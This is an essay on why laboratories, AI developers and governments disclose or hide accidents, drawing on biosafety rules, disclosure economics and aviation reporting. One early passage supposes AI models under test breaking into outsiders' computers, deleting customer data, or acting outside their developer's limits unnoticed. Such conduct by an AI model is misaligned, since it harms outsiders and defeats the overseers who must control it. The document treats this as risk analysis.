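# Disclosure of laboratory accidents: the incentives of laboratories and governments, and what the public gets to know

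## Who knows about a laboratory accident, and what it costs them to say so

Disclosing a laboratory accident means telling someone outside the laboratory about it, whether a regulator, a person it affected, or the public. Biological laboratories have the longest record of accidents. Workers prick themselves with infected needles, drop culture plates, and ship samples of bacteria that they wrongly believe are dead. More recently, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have also had accidents. In both fields, the people who know most about an accident are usually those who caused it, or who employ, fund or supervise whoever did, and they often stand to lose by disclosing it. Official statements and accident statistics depend largely on what those people choose to report.

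### Accidents, near misses and incidents

An accident is an unintended event in a laboratory's work that harms people, property or systems, or lets something dangerous out. The World Health Organization (WHO) similarly defines an accident in its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) as an inadvertent occurrence that results in actual harm, such as infection, injury or contamination of the environment. A near miss could have become an accident but did no harm. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) count an event as a near miss if somebody had to respond to it but no infection or other consequence followed.

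"Incident" is a broader term that covers both accidents and near misses, though official bodies differ on this. *Biological Laboratories* (2010), a study by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses "incident" only for events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and puts accidents in a separate, more serious category. One agency's count of incidents may therefore include deaths while another's excludes them.

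A laboratory-acquired infection is one caught through laboratory work. WHO includes infections that can reasonably be assumed to have come from the work, which takes judgement. A technician who runs a fever in January may have caught something at work or from her children. GAO points out that US state disease registries generally do not collect the source of an infection. A case can therefore go unrecorded as laboratory-acquired even if no one hides it.

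AI developers have accidents of the same general kind as laboratory infections. A developer tests its models partly by giving them tools, tasks and sometimes access to the internet. It is an accident if a model under test breaks into an outsider's computer or deletes a customer's data, and a near miss if an engineer or a monitoring program stops the model in time. People worry most about loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer does not notice or cannot stop it in time. As with an escaped germ, the harm may appear somewhere with no visible link to the laboratory, and the developer may have the only logs that connect the two.

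### One needle-stick, from the bench to foreign governments

Suppose a technician at an American university is injecting mice with a genetically modified strain of the plague bacterium. She works in a high-containment laboratory at the third of four biosafety levels, which is for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease if inhaled. A mouse twists and the needle goes through both her gloves. *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023), from the London policy institute Chatham House, lists needle-sticks among the important causes of known accidents worldwide.

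A technician who has an accident while alone can at first decide whether anyone else will know. Her university will have a rule about reporting it. At Florida Atlantic University, for instance, investigators and their staff must tell the biosafety officer about any significant incident within 24 hours. But nobody can enforce such a rule if only she knows about the accident. She may expect that if she reports it, she will be blamed or lose access to the laboratory, or that her supervisor will quietly not renew her contract. Research by Chatham House describes laboratories where workers do not report accidents because senior people have created a culture of fear. Even at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, an advisory panel quoted by Relias Media found staff who feared repercussions for themselves or for the agency.

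A worker who reports an accident will probably first tell her supervisor, who is often the scientist who holds the grant. An investigation may close the laboratory for weeks and spoil an experiment that took a year to set up. Virginia Tech requires the supervisor to complete an accident report immediately after an injury or exposure, and encourages injured workers to file it themselves if the supervisor is slow.

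The next person to know is the biosafety officer, who oversees the safe handling of germs across the institution and has to judge whether an event is reportable. Guidance from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, exempts most minor spills of low-risk agents if they stayed inside containment and staff cleaned them up properly. Colorado State University (2022) passes this guidance on to its researchers and advises them to ask NIH in doubtful cases. A plague needle-stick is clearly reportable, but a torn outer glove might be a doubtful case. An officer who reports every torn glove makes the employer look careless and annoys the scientists, whose candour the officer depends on.

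At Virginia Tech the officer reports to the institutional biosafety committee. The committee ordinarily has 30 days to report significant problems and research-related accidents to NIH, but NIH's guidelines require the university to report a needle-stick at biosafety level 3 immediately. WHO describes a biosafety committee as an independent review group, but it answers to senior management, and at this stage the institution's own interests have their full effect.

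The largest risk of disclosing a laboratory accident is financial. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains draft biosafety rules that would make compliance a condition of NIH funding. The rules would cover all research that an institution conducts or sponsors, whoever pays for it. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order aimed at research that makes pathogens more dangerous, goes further by directing agencies to add a penalty term to every life-science grant and contract. Under that term, a violation can bring immediate loss of federal funding and up to five years' ineligibility for more, and a researcher's violation may count as the employer's.

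Those penalties are for breaking rules, and a needle-stick is not in itself a breach. But an honest account of an accident often reveals one. For example, the technician may have been working alone when she should not have been, or her training may have lapsed. A university's lawyers therefore have good reason to read the report before it goes out. The technician might also sue, a regulator might suspend the laboratory's permission to hold the bacterium, or a prosecutor might investigate if someone was negligent. GAO found that fear of bad publicity and lost funding can make institutions reluctant to let their staff publish even a scientific account of an infection.

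The national authorities then decide whether to inspect, close the laboratory, or tell anybody else. In the United States, CDC and the Department of Agriculture run a separate programme that requires laboratories to report any theft, loss or release of especially dangerous agents, including the plague bacterium. Officials have their own reasons for discretion. NIH funds much of the research whose accidents are reported to it, CDC runs laboratories itself, and a serious accident raises the question of who approved the work. In many other countries, the accident would not have reached the national authorities. Some have no reporting requirement, and in others, according to Chatham House, an accident may be recorded in a laboratory ledger but never reported nationally.

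If the technician falls ill and infects other people, foreign governments will want to know. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, oblige a government to report outbreaks of international concern, and ministers then decide whether to disclose. Their country may lose trade, tourism and diplomatic standing, and may have to admit foreign inspectors. Chatham House notes that no country would want to be on a list of disease "hotspots" linked to laboratory leaks. Livestock diseases can also harm trade. Foot-and-mouth disease severely damages the trade of a country normally free of it, whether the outbreak began on a farm or in a laboratory.

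*Russia's plague lab mystery* (Young, 2026) reports on the recent death in Siberia of Daria Shipilova, a young worker at the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute. Russian officials attribute her death to severe pneumonia of unknown origin, and deny that she had plague or that the institute had any biosecurity incident. They have not disclosed what caused the pneumonia, or explained why about 200 of her contacts reportedly went into quarantine or under observation. By late October 2026, after more than three weeks, they had still not publicly answered key questions from WHO. One would expect a large quarantine after a plague accident, but a cautious health service might also order one on a suspicion of plague that laboratory tests later ruled out. The test results would largely settle the matter, but the officials who have them work for the government whose reputation is at stake.

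### What speaks for telling

The technician has the strongest reason to speak up, because her life may depend on it. Antibiotics work well against plague if treatment starts early, and a doctor who hears about the needle that day can start them at once. A doctor who sees only a fever several days later may well suspect influenza. Her family and colleagues benefit too. Ritterson and Casagrande judge that a worker who immediately notifies the right people and follows the rules on monitoring and isolation is significantly less likely to infect others. The medical argument for telling the public is weaker. Once the patient is in isolation and doctors have traced her contacts, a press release does nothing for her treatment, although it may help someone the tracers missed.

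Institutions and governments have to consider whether a concealed accident will be discovered. Canadian inspectors, for example, compare a laboratory's internal incident records with what it reported to the government, according to *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*. This can expose a manager who withheld a report, but not a technician who wrote nothing down. Illness is more likely to reveal an accident, since injuries and deaths are hard to conceal, and anyone who hid the exposure will then have to answer for that as well. The risk of staying silent therefore depends on the event, and it is very low for a near miss because nothing will happen later to reveal it. However, workers are generally less afraid to admit an error that hurt nobody, which GAO sees as an advantage for near-miss reporting.

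Disclosing accidents can also build trust, but slowly. Neighbours who have seen a laboratory admit small accidents have some reason to believe it when it denies a large one. Managers can reasonably doubt whether that trust will come soon enough to help them, or whether the public will only remember the accidents.

When a laboratory does not report an accident, other laboratories lose the chance to learn from it. Two microbiologists died in July and December 2000 after catching *Neisseria meningitidis*, a cause of meningitis, at work. Investigators searched for earlier cases and found 14 unreported laboratory-acquired infections with the same bacterium, eight of them fatal. GAO concluded that the two deaths might have been prevented had the earlier cases been known, though a warning helps only if people read it and change how they work. Ritterson and Casagrande recount a similar failure in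 aviation, where a United Airlines crew narrowly escaped an error and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not spread to the rest of the industry. Weeks later, in 1974, the same error led to the crash of TWA flight 514 near Washington, which killed 92 people.

If the laboratories behind those 14 infections had published them, they alone would have faced the embarrassment, the inspections and perhaps a lawsuit. Most of the benefit would have gone to people in other laboratories, who would probably never have known they had benefited. Economists call this kind of benefit a positive externality, and people left to themselves tend to supply too little of it. Every laboratory is better off if all the others report, but each is tempted to keep quiet itself. Public accident counts make this worse, because a laboratory that reports conscientiously looks more dangerous than one that reports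 nothing. Ritterson and Casagrande found institutions holding back because they did not want to get a reputation for being unsafe by reporting too much.

### Telling whom, and under what protection

Governments have tried to change this balance with mandatory and voluntary reporting systems. A mandatory system requires a laboratory to report certain events, by law or as a condition of funding. A voluntary one lets the laboratory or the worker decide. GAO reviewed other industries and concluded that mandatory reporting suits serious accidents and enforcement, while voluntary reporting suits near misses, where the aim is to learn. The two differ less in practice, because even under a legal duty most systems depend on self-reporting, in which people tell an authority about their own accident or breach before the authority has found it.

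A confidential report goes to a body that keeps the reporter's identity, or the report itself, from the public. Its staff can call the reporter to ask what happened, which is impossible if the report is anonymous. Anonymity also offers almost no protection in a small laboratory, where only one person may do a particular experiment. Some systems also give reporters limited immunity. Pilots who report a mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US space agency NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator, escape certain penalties unless they acted criminally or negligently. The studies that GAO reviewed suggest that pilots would not report without that protection. In 2010, GAO favoured a voluntary system with strong confidentiality for all US biological laboratories. According to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, as of 2023 nobody had created an anonymous, voluntary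 and non-punitive system even for laboratories handling the most dangerous pathogens.

When reports are confidential, a university can meet every duty it has by reporting a needle-stick to NIH, and the people who live across the road may never hear of it. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes with regret that US reporting of such events is not public. The Intercept (2022), a news outlet, obtained more than 5,500 pages of NIH documents containing 18 years of incident reports. They described hundreds of accidents that NIH already knew about, some in laboratories at the two highest biosafety levels, though most caused no infection.

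In its *Draft Incident Reporting Template* (2026), NIH proposes to close much of this gap by requiring institutions to post their incident reports on their own public websites, redacted and in lay language as far as possible. Neighbours would learn much more than they do now, but each report would also carry more risk for its author. Ritterson and Casagrande found that institutions were already reluctant to share information about incidents because they could not control who would see it next, including newspapers. Under such a rule, the public could learn more about each reported incident, but institutions might report fewer of them.

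AI developers are having the same argument at an earlier stage. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates incident reporting, a formal notice to a government authority after a defined event, from information sharing, a continuing and usually voluntary exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others. The forum would leave most near misses to the voluntary channel because, it argues, companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Experience in aviation gives that argument some support. But the forum's members would also have to file the mandatory reports, and they gain from a narrow definition of what is reportable. Under the agreement they signed in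 March 2025, they have begun by sharing information with one another, which does not directly inform the public.

The evidence on how people behave under these pressures is very uneven. Economic theory can predict when silence is advantageous, given assumptions about what the audience will infer from it. Experiments and rule changes show how penalties and protections affect reporting, though many of them took place outside laboratories. In surveys, workers say whether they kept quiet. Official counts show how many reports arrived, not how many accidents happened. Past accidents, the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 and the AI accidents of 2026 show in detail what officials and companies said and when, but known accidents cannot reveal how many others never came to light. Legal texts establish who must tell whom. Independent investigators can check an institution's account against its records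 if the institution lets them see the records.

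## What economic theory predicts about admitting an accident

An institution that has had an accident can admit it and take a fairly predictable loss, or stay silent and risk exposure. In the simplest economic model, it admits the accident if the loss from admitting it is smaller than the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss from exposure. Suppose the institution loses 20 units if it admits the accident and 50 if it is exposed, because regulators and the public then punish the concealment as well as the accident. If the chance of exposure is 30%, the expected loss from silence is 15, so the institution stays silent. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is 25, so it admits the accident. The two losses are equal when the chance is 40%.

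A legal duty to report changes the amounts in this calculation, but people still make it. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that companies under such a duty weigh the cost of complying against the penalties they would pay if caught.

The chance of exposure depends a good deal on how many people know. If five people know about an accident, and each independently has a 10% chance of talking, the chance that at least one of them talks is 41%. That is just enough to make admission the better choice in the example above. With four people the chance is 34%, and the institution stays silent. A technician who alone knows about her needle-stick is much less likely to be exposed than the director of an institute where forty people saw the ambulance.

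The rule is crude in several ways. Nobody knows the chance of exposure exactly, and a manager who has kept one accident quiet may come to underestimate that chance. The person who decides may not face the consequences, since a director who retires in two years can leave a later exposure to a successor. The rule also leaves out the benefit of disclosure to other laboratories. Economists have been most interested in another problem. Under the rule, silence does an institution no harm until somebody uncovers the accident, but people who know that the institution has something to report may draw conclusions from its silence alone.

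### Why silence should give a laboratory away

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. A box may hold 0 to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the label blank or understate the number, but may not lie. A buyer who sees a blank label can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. The seller therefore does best to print the true number.

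The argument carries over to laboratories if we give each one a safety record between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), with equal numbers at every level. A funder wants to know the records, and each laboratory wants the funder to think well of it. If no laboratory publishes its record, the funder can only assume the average, 0.5, so every laboratory above 0.5 gains by publishing. Once those have published, the silent ones lie between 0 and 0.5 and average 0.25, so the laboratories above 0.25 publish too. The average of those still silent falls to 0.125, then to about 0.06, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until all have published except the very worst, which have nothing to gain by it.

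*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Smith, gives a short proof that the process cannot stop halfway. If a group of laboratories with different records stayed silent, the funder would credit each of them with the group's average. The best laboratory in the group would then disclose its record, because it is better than the average. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", meaning that the buyer assumes anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable.

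People rarely conclude that a laboratory that says nothing about accidents has had the worst one possible, as this argument taken literally implies. They are mostly right not to, because the proof needs conditions that laboratories rarely meet. Grossman assumes that sellers do not lie, that checking a statement costs nothing, and that buyers know the seller knows the product's quality. Milgrom adds that the buyer must be able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". A buyer can count the apples in a box, but an empty accident log is much harder to check, because it looks the same whether nothing happened or nobody wrote anything down. A laboratory that has had no accidents therefore cannot easily prove it, and the unravelling is supposed to start with proofs from good laboratories.

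Grossman has a partial remedy for goods whose quality nobody can check. The seller can offer a warranty against something the buyer can observe, such as a car breaking down, and a seller who refuses to give a full warranty reveals that the quality is low. It is hard to think of a good equivalent for a laboratory. A university could promise to compensate any neighbour it infects, but a neighbour with a fever usually cannot show where the infection came from.

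Unravelling also requires an attentive audience. In one version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, so the salesman reports that many and chooses the most favourable. A university's safety report may likewise be accurate and still leave out the worst events. A careful reader can infer that the omitted events are no better than the worst one included, but not how much worse they are.

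### When disclosure is costly, or ignorance is believable

Accounting researchers took up the question in the 1980s because company managers plainly do withhold information. Verrecchia argued in 1983 that a company loses something by disclosing, whether the news is good or bad. A laboratory might have to pay an outside auditor to certify its record, or reveal to rival scientists what it is working on. Suppose this loss is 0.1 on the same scale as the safety records. Laboratories below 0.2 then stay silent. Their average is 0.1, so the funder credits any silent laboratory with 0.1. A laboratory at exactly 0.2 would also end up with 0.1 if it published, because it would lose 0.1 by doing so, and it therefore gains nothing from publishing. With evenly spread records, the threshold in Smith's version of the model is always twice the loss, and once the loss reaches 0.5 no laboratory publishes.

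Verrecchia's fixed cost of disclosure does not include the embarrassment of a bad record, which already appears in the funder's lower opinion. It fits accidents poorly because most of the expense depends on what the laboratory discloses. A laboratory that announces a clean year does not have to deal with inspectors, lawyers and a suspended permit. Smith notes that critics often ask why the cost should be the same for good and bad news. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) offers a more general theory in which the cost may vary with what the institution privately knows, and Verrecchia's fixed cost is a special case.

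*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises two of Verrecchia's results. The higher the cost of disclosure, the more favourable a record must be before its owner publishes it. Institutions also publish more when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information does them more damage. A laboratory that keeps vague records therefore has less to lose by withholding them.

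Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information whose release would not affect the company's future earnings. His explanation was that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has the information. Jung and Kwon developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). Some managers say nothing because they know nothing, and they cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

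Suppose 100 laboratories have records spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and only half of them know their own record. The 50 that don't know must stay silent, and their records average 0.5. Of the 50 that know, those below about 0.41 also stay silent. There are about 21 of these, with an average record of about 0.21. All 71 silent laboratories together then average about 0.41, so a laboratory at 0.41 gets the same credit whether it publishes or not. Publishing helps laboratories above that threshold and hurts those below it. If p is the share of laboratories that do not know their record, the threshold is √p / (1 + √p).

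If 90% of laboratories know their record, the threshold falls to about 0.24. Silence now looks much worse, because only 10 of the 32 silent laboratories don't know their record. But the number hiding their record is about 22, almost the same as the 21 before. A larger share of the informed laboratories publish, but there are more informed laboratories. The number falls only when nearly all laboratories know their record. If 99 of the 100 did, about nine would still conceal it.

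Smith suggests that costs are the likelier reason for silence when outsiders are sure that managers have the information, and that ignorance is a better explanation when outsiders can't tell when or whether news has arrived, as with the results of a drug trial. Laboratory accidents can fit either case. After an explosion, everyone knows that the managers know about it. When a worker inhales a few droplets from a faulty centrifuge, the managers may not know, and if they do, they can pretend not to.

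Outsiders also misread what institutions tell them, and *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) adds this to both kinds of model. In the version with possible ignorance, more misreading leads to more disclosure. A funder who reads reports carelessly still knows that laboratories that publish are better than those that do not, and gives a mediocre publisher some of the credit that belongs to better ones. Publishing then benefits laboratories that would otherwise have kept quiet. Where disclosure is costly and few institutions are truly unable to disclose, the same conditions can produce several stable outcomes. Two countries with identical laboratories could therefore settle into different habits of openness, each reasonable given what people there expect.

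As Smith acknowledges, managers disclose bad news far more often than these models can explain. In the usual model, managers care only about today's share price. Real managers also worry about lawsuits if they delay, and may want a reputation for candour. The heads of laboratories have similar reasons to disclose, since they will deal with the same regulator and neighbours for years.

### The temptation not to find out

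Dye treated ignorance as a matter of luck, but a laboratory can also choose to stay ignorant by not testing its staff for infections, not keeping logs, or not asking why an air filter failed. Disclosure rules affect that choice because a laboratory cannot report what it does not know.

Suppose a laboratory is considering regular blood tests for its workers. The tests cost 1 and have a 10% chance of revealing an infection nobody had noticed. Finding it would be worth 30 to the laboratory, which could treat the worker and repair the equipment before anyone else fell ill. Telling the public about it would cost 50. If the laboratory may keep the result to itself, the tests bring an average benefit of 3 at a cost of 1, so it runs them. If it must publish the result, publicity adds an average cost of 5, so it cancels the tests. The public hears nothing either way, but with a duty to publish, an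 infected worker also goes untreated.

The standard formal treatment, Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), supports this worry only in part. It compares voluntary with required disclosure when people can choose whether to investigate something before they trade it. A duty to disclose can discourage useful investigation by buyers. An oil company would have little reason to pay for a survey if it had to tell a farmer about the oil under his field before buying the land. For sellers, though, Shavell concludes that a duty to disclose is socially desirable. Sellers who are allowed to hide bad results investigate too much, because they can disclose only the good ones.

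A laboratory looks more like Shavell's seller, since it is investigating its own affairs. But a seller who learns something useful about a house can recover the cost of the survey in the price. A laboratory cannot charge the outsiders who benefit from what it learns, so it has too little reason to investigate even without a duty to publish, and such a duty can remove the little reason it has. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* weakens Shavell's conclusion in another way. If owners already know more than outsiders before they investigate, as a laboratory director does after hearing a centrifuge rattle for a month, required disclosure no longer gives the best result, and voluntary disclosure does better under certain conditions.

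A regulator can require laboratories to investigate as well as to report. If it requires a blood test every six months, it can see whether a laboratory has skipped one, even without knowing what the test would have found. This works for routine checks, but it is much harder to require a laboratory to investigate an odd result that nobody expected.

### A discount for those who confess

Regulators can also encourage confession by lowering the fine for those who confess. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how much lower it has to be. Suppose the fine for a breach is 1 million dollars and an offender has a 20% chance of being caught. The expected fine for staying silent is 200,000 dollars. If the regulator charges slightly less than that to anyone who confesses before being caught, offenders do better to confess. The breach remains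 about as unattractive as before, because anyone considering it still expects to pay about 200,000 dollars. The same rule holds for accidental harm, such as a chemical discharge that a firm took precautions against.

The authority saves money because it need not inspect laboratories that have confessed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 laboratories have committed a breach and inspectors visit a fifth of all laboratories. Without confessions, they make 200 visits. If all 100 offenders confess, they visit a fifth of the remaining 900, or 180, which is a modest saving. The saving is much larger when the authority knows that something has happened and is looking for the laboratory responsible. If an unusual strain of a bacterium turns up in a city with twenty laboratories, a confession from one means that investigators don't have to inspect the other nineteen. Kaplow and Shavell also mention that early reports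 may help limit the harm, which for an infection could matter far more than the inspectors' time.

The right discount depends on how much evidence the authority has. With almost none, it is unlikely to detect the breach, so it must set a low fee. If investigators have gathered enough to make detection 70% likely, the authority can charge up to 700,000 dollars. Mistakes by inspectors reduce the fee that offenders will accept, which falls to 150,000 dollars if inspectors overlook a quarter of the breaches in the laboratories they visit. Offenders who dislike risk will pay somewhat more than the expected fine, because confession gives them certainty.

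Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people still fail to report. The discount may be too small, and they observe that actual discounts are often modest even where detection is far from certain. Some offenders underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, or do not realise they have broken a rule. Others know that detection is unlikely in their own case. A laboratory with a 5% chance of detection expects to pay only 50,000 dollars if it stays silent, so it will not confess if confessing means paying 200,000. This is a problem for laboratory safety because regulators most need laboratories to report the accidents that leave the fewest traces outside.

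In this model, the regulator sets the whole cost of confessing. A real laboratory may also lose grants and goodwill, and the regulator cannot reduce those losses. Suppose that publicity costs the laboratory 100,000 dollars whether it confesses or the inspectors find the breach. If it confesses, it pays the fee plus 100,000 dollars for certain. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of losing 1.1 million dollars, an average loss of 220,000. It therefore has a reason to confess only if the fee is no more than 120,000 dollars. If publicity costs 250,000 dollars, the fee has to be zero, and above that even a complete amnesty will not persuade the laboratory to report. Confidential reporting removes the cost of publicity for as long as the report stays secret.

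### Governments deciding whether to report

*Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) applies similar reasoning to governments. In its model, a government first decides how much to spend on watching for disease. If it detects an outbreak, it chooses whether to tell WHO. Reporting brings medical help, which makes a full epidemic less likely, but it also leads other countries to impose trade sanctions to protect themselves. The government reports if the sanctions cost it less than the help is worth.

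Suppose an epidemic would cost a country 1,000, and reporting the outbreak would bring help that reduces the probability of an epidemic from 50% to 20%. The help is then worth 300, so the government reports the outbreak if sanctions would cost 250 and conceals it if they would cost 400. After Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned its food, and it lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the disease itself cost in health and productivity. Concealment is more likely because the government ignores the deaths an epidemic would cause abroad, and its trading partners ignore the losses their sanctions cause.

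WHO has no legal power to punish a country for not reporting an outbreak. It also cannot credibly threaten to withhold help, because once the country does report the outbreak, WHO will want to contain it.

Sanctions imposed before a country reports an outbreak can encourage it to report, because it then has less to lose by doing so. In 2005, for example, Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries that had found no bird flu in their animals. If a country loses 150 by staying silent and 400 by reporting, reporting adds only 250 to its losses, so help worth 300 is enough to persuade it. Malani and Laxminarayan also describe a form of unravelling among countries. If WHO could audit a country's surveillance and credibly establish how likely an outbreak is there, the safest countries would ask for an audit to escape these advance sanctions. Foreigners would then judge the remaining countries to be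 riskier, and the next safest would ask for audits too.

Better tests can discourage reporting. When foreigners trust a country's tests, they punish a positive result more severely and worry less when they hear nothing. In the example, losses from sanctions after a report might rise to 450, while losses from staying silent fall to 50. The difference of 400 exceeds the 300 that medical help is worth, so the government conceals the outbreak again. But tests with fewer false alarms also make a report more valuable, because a government gets little from medical help if the alarm is false. If only 80% of positive results are real, help is worth 240 rather than 300. Malani and Laxminarayan stress that better tests may reduce reporting, but do not claim that they must.

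In this model, a government that would never report an outbreak has no reason to look for one. This assumes that the country cannot contain an outbreak without help. If it can, it will look for its own sake and may still tell nobody, just as a laboratory may quietly treat its own worker. In the published version, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, Malani and Laxminarayan (2011) add that informal news of outbreaks is less likely than better tests to discourage disclosure. In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) looked for these reporting incentives in 54 African countries' reports of meningitis.

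The model treats a government as one person making one decision. Within a country, local officials usually learn of an outbreak first and have their own interests. Saak and Hennessy (2016), in *A model of reporting and controlling outbreaks by public health agencies*, point out that when a central agency cannot help everyone who asks, local agencies may make their requests strategically. A government that expects many future outbreaks may also report a small one to keep its trading partners' confidence, but a model with a single outbreak cannot capture this.

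A more serious problem is that the incentives that persuade governments to report outbreaks do much less to make them admit that an outbreak began with a laboratory accident. Foreign help comes in response to the outbreak, whatever its source, so a government can report the cases, receive vaccines and doctors, and say nothing about the laboratory. Knowing the origin may help doctors identify the strain or decide which workers to trace, but otherwise admitting it brings the government blame and little extra help.

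### What a denial is worth

Outsiders usually have to judge an institution's statement without seeing its records. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how far a denial should change their minds. To apply it, they need to know how likely the institution would be to deny an accident if one had happened, and how likely if none had.

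Suppose the chance of an accident is 10% before the institution says anything. Imagine 1,000 such cases, 100 with an accident and 900 without. An institution that has had no accident always denies having had one, which gives 900 true denials. If an institution that has had an accident denies it 90% of the time, there are also 90 false denials among the 990 total, so a denial lowers the chance of an accident only slightly, from 10% to about 9%. If it would deny a real accident only 20% of the time, there are 20 false denials among 920, and a denial lowers the chance to about 2%.

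| Chance that it would deny a real accident | Chance of an accident after a denial, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% |
| 20% | 2% | 17% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 5% |

Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A denial from the first institution is 1.1 times as probable if there was no accident as if there was one, and a denial from the second is five times as probable. Milgrom calls news neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth, and proves that neutral news should leave everyone's beliefs unchanged. A denial is neutral if the institution would issue it whether or not there had been an accident. Such a denial is not evidence of an accident, although people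 who distrust the institution often treat it as such.

Honesty alone does not make a denial informative. Suppose an institution never lies but tests so little that it misses half of its accidents. It will sincerely deny the ones it missed, so if the chance of an accident was 10% before the denial, it is still about 5% afterward. An institution that chose not to look can therefore issue truthful denials that are nearly worthless, and it is more useful to ask what it did to find out. If the same officials repeat a denial five times without checking anything new, the last four add no information.

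An institution's silence can also be evidence that a rumoured accident happened. Suppose an institution normally answers 80% of false rumours within a day, but only 30% of true ones. A day of silence is then 3.5 times as likely if the rumour is true, and would raise a 10% chance that it is true to 28%. If the institution never comments on rumours, its silence is not evidence either way. The same reasoning applies to a refusal to hand over records. A government that withholds almost everything from foreigners would probably have withheld an innocent laboratory's records too, which is one reason people interpret the missing records in the COVID-19 dispute so differently.

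The arithmetic is simple, but the percentages used in it are mostly guesses. No one has a list of all the accidents an institution has had, so no one can say what share of them it denied. False denials are known only from cases where the truth got out. People tend to fill the gap with their general opinion of the institution, and two people with different opinions of it can both apply Bayes' rule correctly and still disagree about the accident.

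It is often easier to judge how likely a false denial is to be exposed. The institution at the start of this section, which loses 20 by admitting an accident and 50 if it is exposed, would admit an accident if it thought exposure more than 40% likely and conceal it otherwise. If it denies that a fire killed three people in the middle of a city, almost everyone can believe it, whatever they think of its character, because people would discover the lie within a day. Outsiders learn very little when it denies that a technician caught a mild infection last winter.

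## What experiments and changes of rule show about reporting

Surveys that ask people whether they reported an accident give only weak evidence of why they did or didn't. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 872 nurses at a Chinese infectious-disease hospital. Exposed nurses without permanent contracts were 30% more likely than those with them to have left an exposure unreported, after adjustment for age, rank and several other differences. They may have feared for their jobs, but they may also have differed from permanent staff in ways the survey didn't measure. Tang and colleagues say their design cannot establish cause. Researchers learn more if they can change the incentive themselves, or study what happened when a regulator changed it.

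Almost nobody has run experiments on accident reporting in research laboratories or changed the rules for it there. The evidence comes from a game played for money and from aviation, railways, factories, hospitals and nuclear plants, so applying it to a laboratory technician with a needle-stick injury requires some care.

### A disclosure game

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling prediction in a controlled experiment. A computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it to one player, the sender. The sender could reveal the number to a second player, the receiver, or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, and senders earned more the higher the receiver guessed.

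Complete unravelling would leave only the senders with a 1 silent, and receivers would guess 1 whenever they heard nothing.

Real senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders withheld bad numbers because they expected receivers to guess too high, and their stated expectations were right on average. If receivers guess 2 when they hear nothing, a sender with a 1 gains by staying silent, and a sender with a 2 loses nothing.

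The excess trust appeared when players did not get repeated feedback about the true numbers. The public is in a similar position, because it seldom learns what had happened when a laboratory reported nothing. A regulator who inspects the same laboratories every year gets something closer to feedback and should become harder to fool.

The game also made disclosure unusually easy. Every receiver knew that the sender had a number, revealing it cost nothing, and nobody could doubt it once revealed. These conditions rarely hold for laboratories, so one would expect laboratories to conceal more than the players did. But the players had no patients to protect and no legal duty to speak, and they risked only small sums. The experiment is good evidence that people infer too little from silence, but weak evidence of how often a laboratory director would keep quiet.

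### Pilots, airlines and railways

The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of the investigation into the 1974 crash of TWA flight 514. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, ran the programme at first and received few reports. Within a year it handed the programme to NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. NASA's staff follow up with the reporter, remove the names of people, airlines and airports, and destroy the part of the original that identifies the sender, so that no court can demand it later. By 2010, according to GAO, NASA was receiving about 50,000 reports a year. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares nine safety-critical industries, puts the total number of reports at more than two million.

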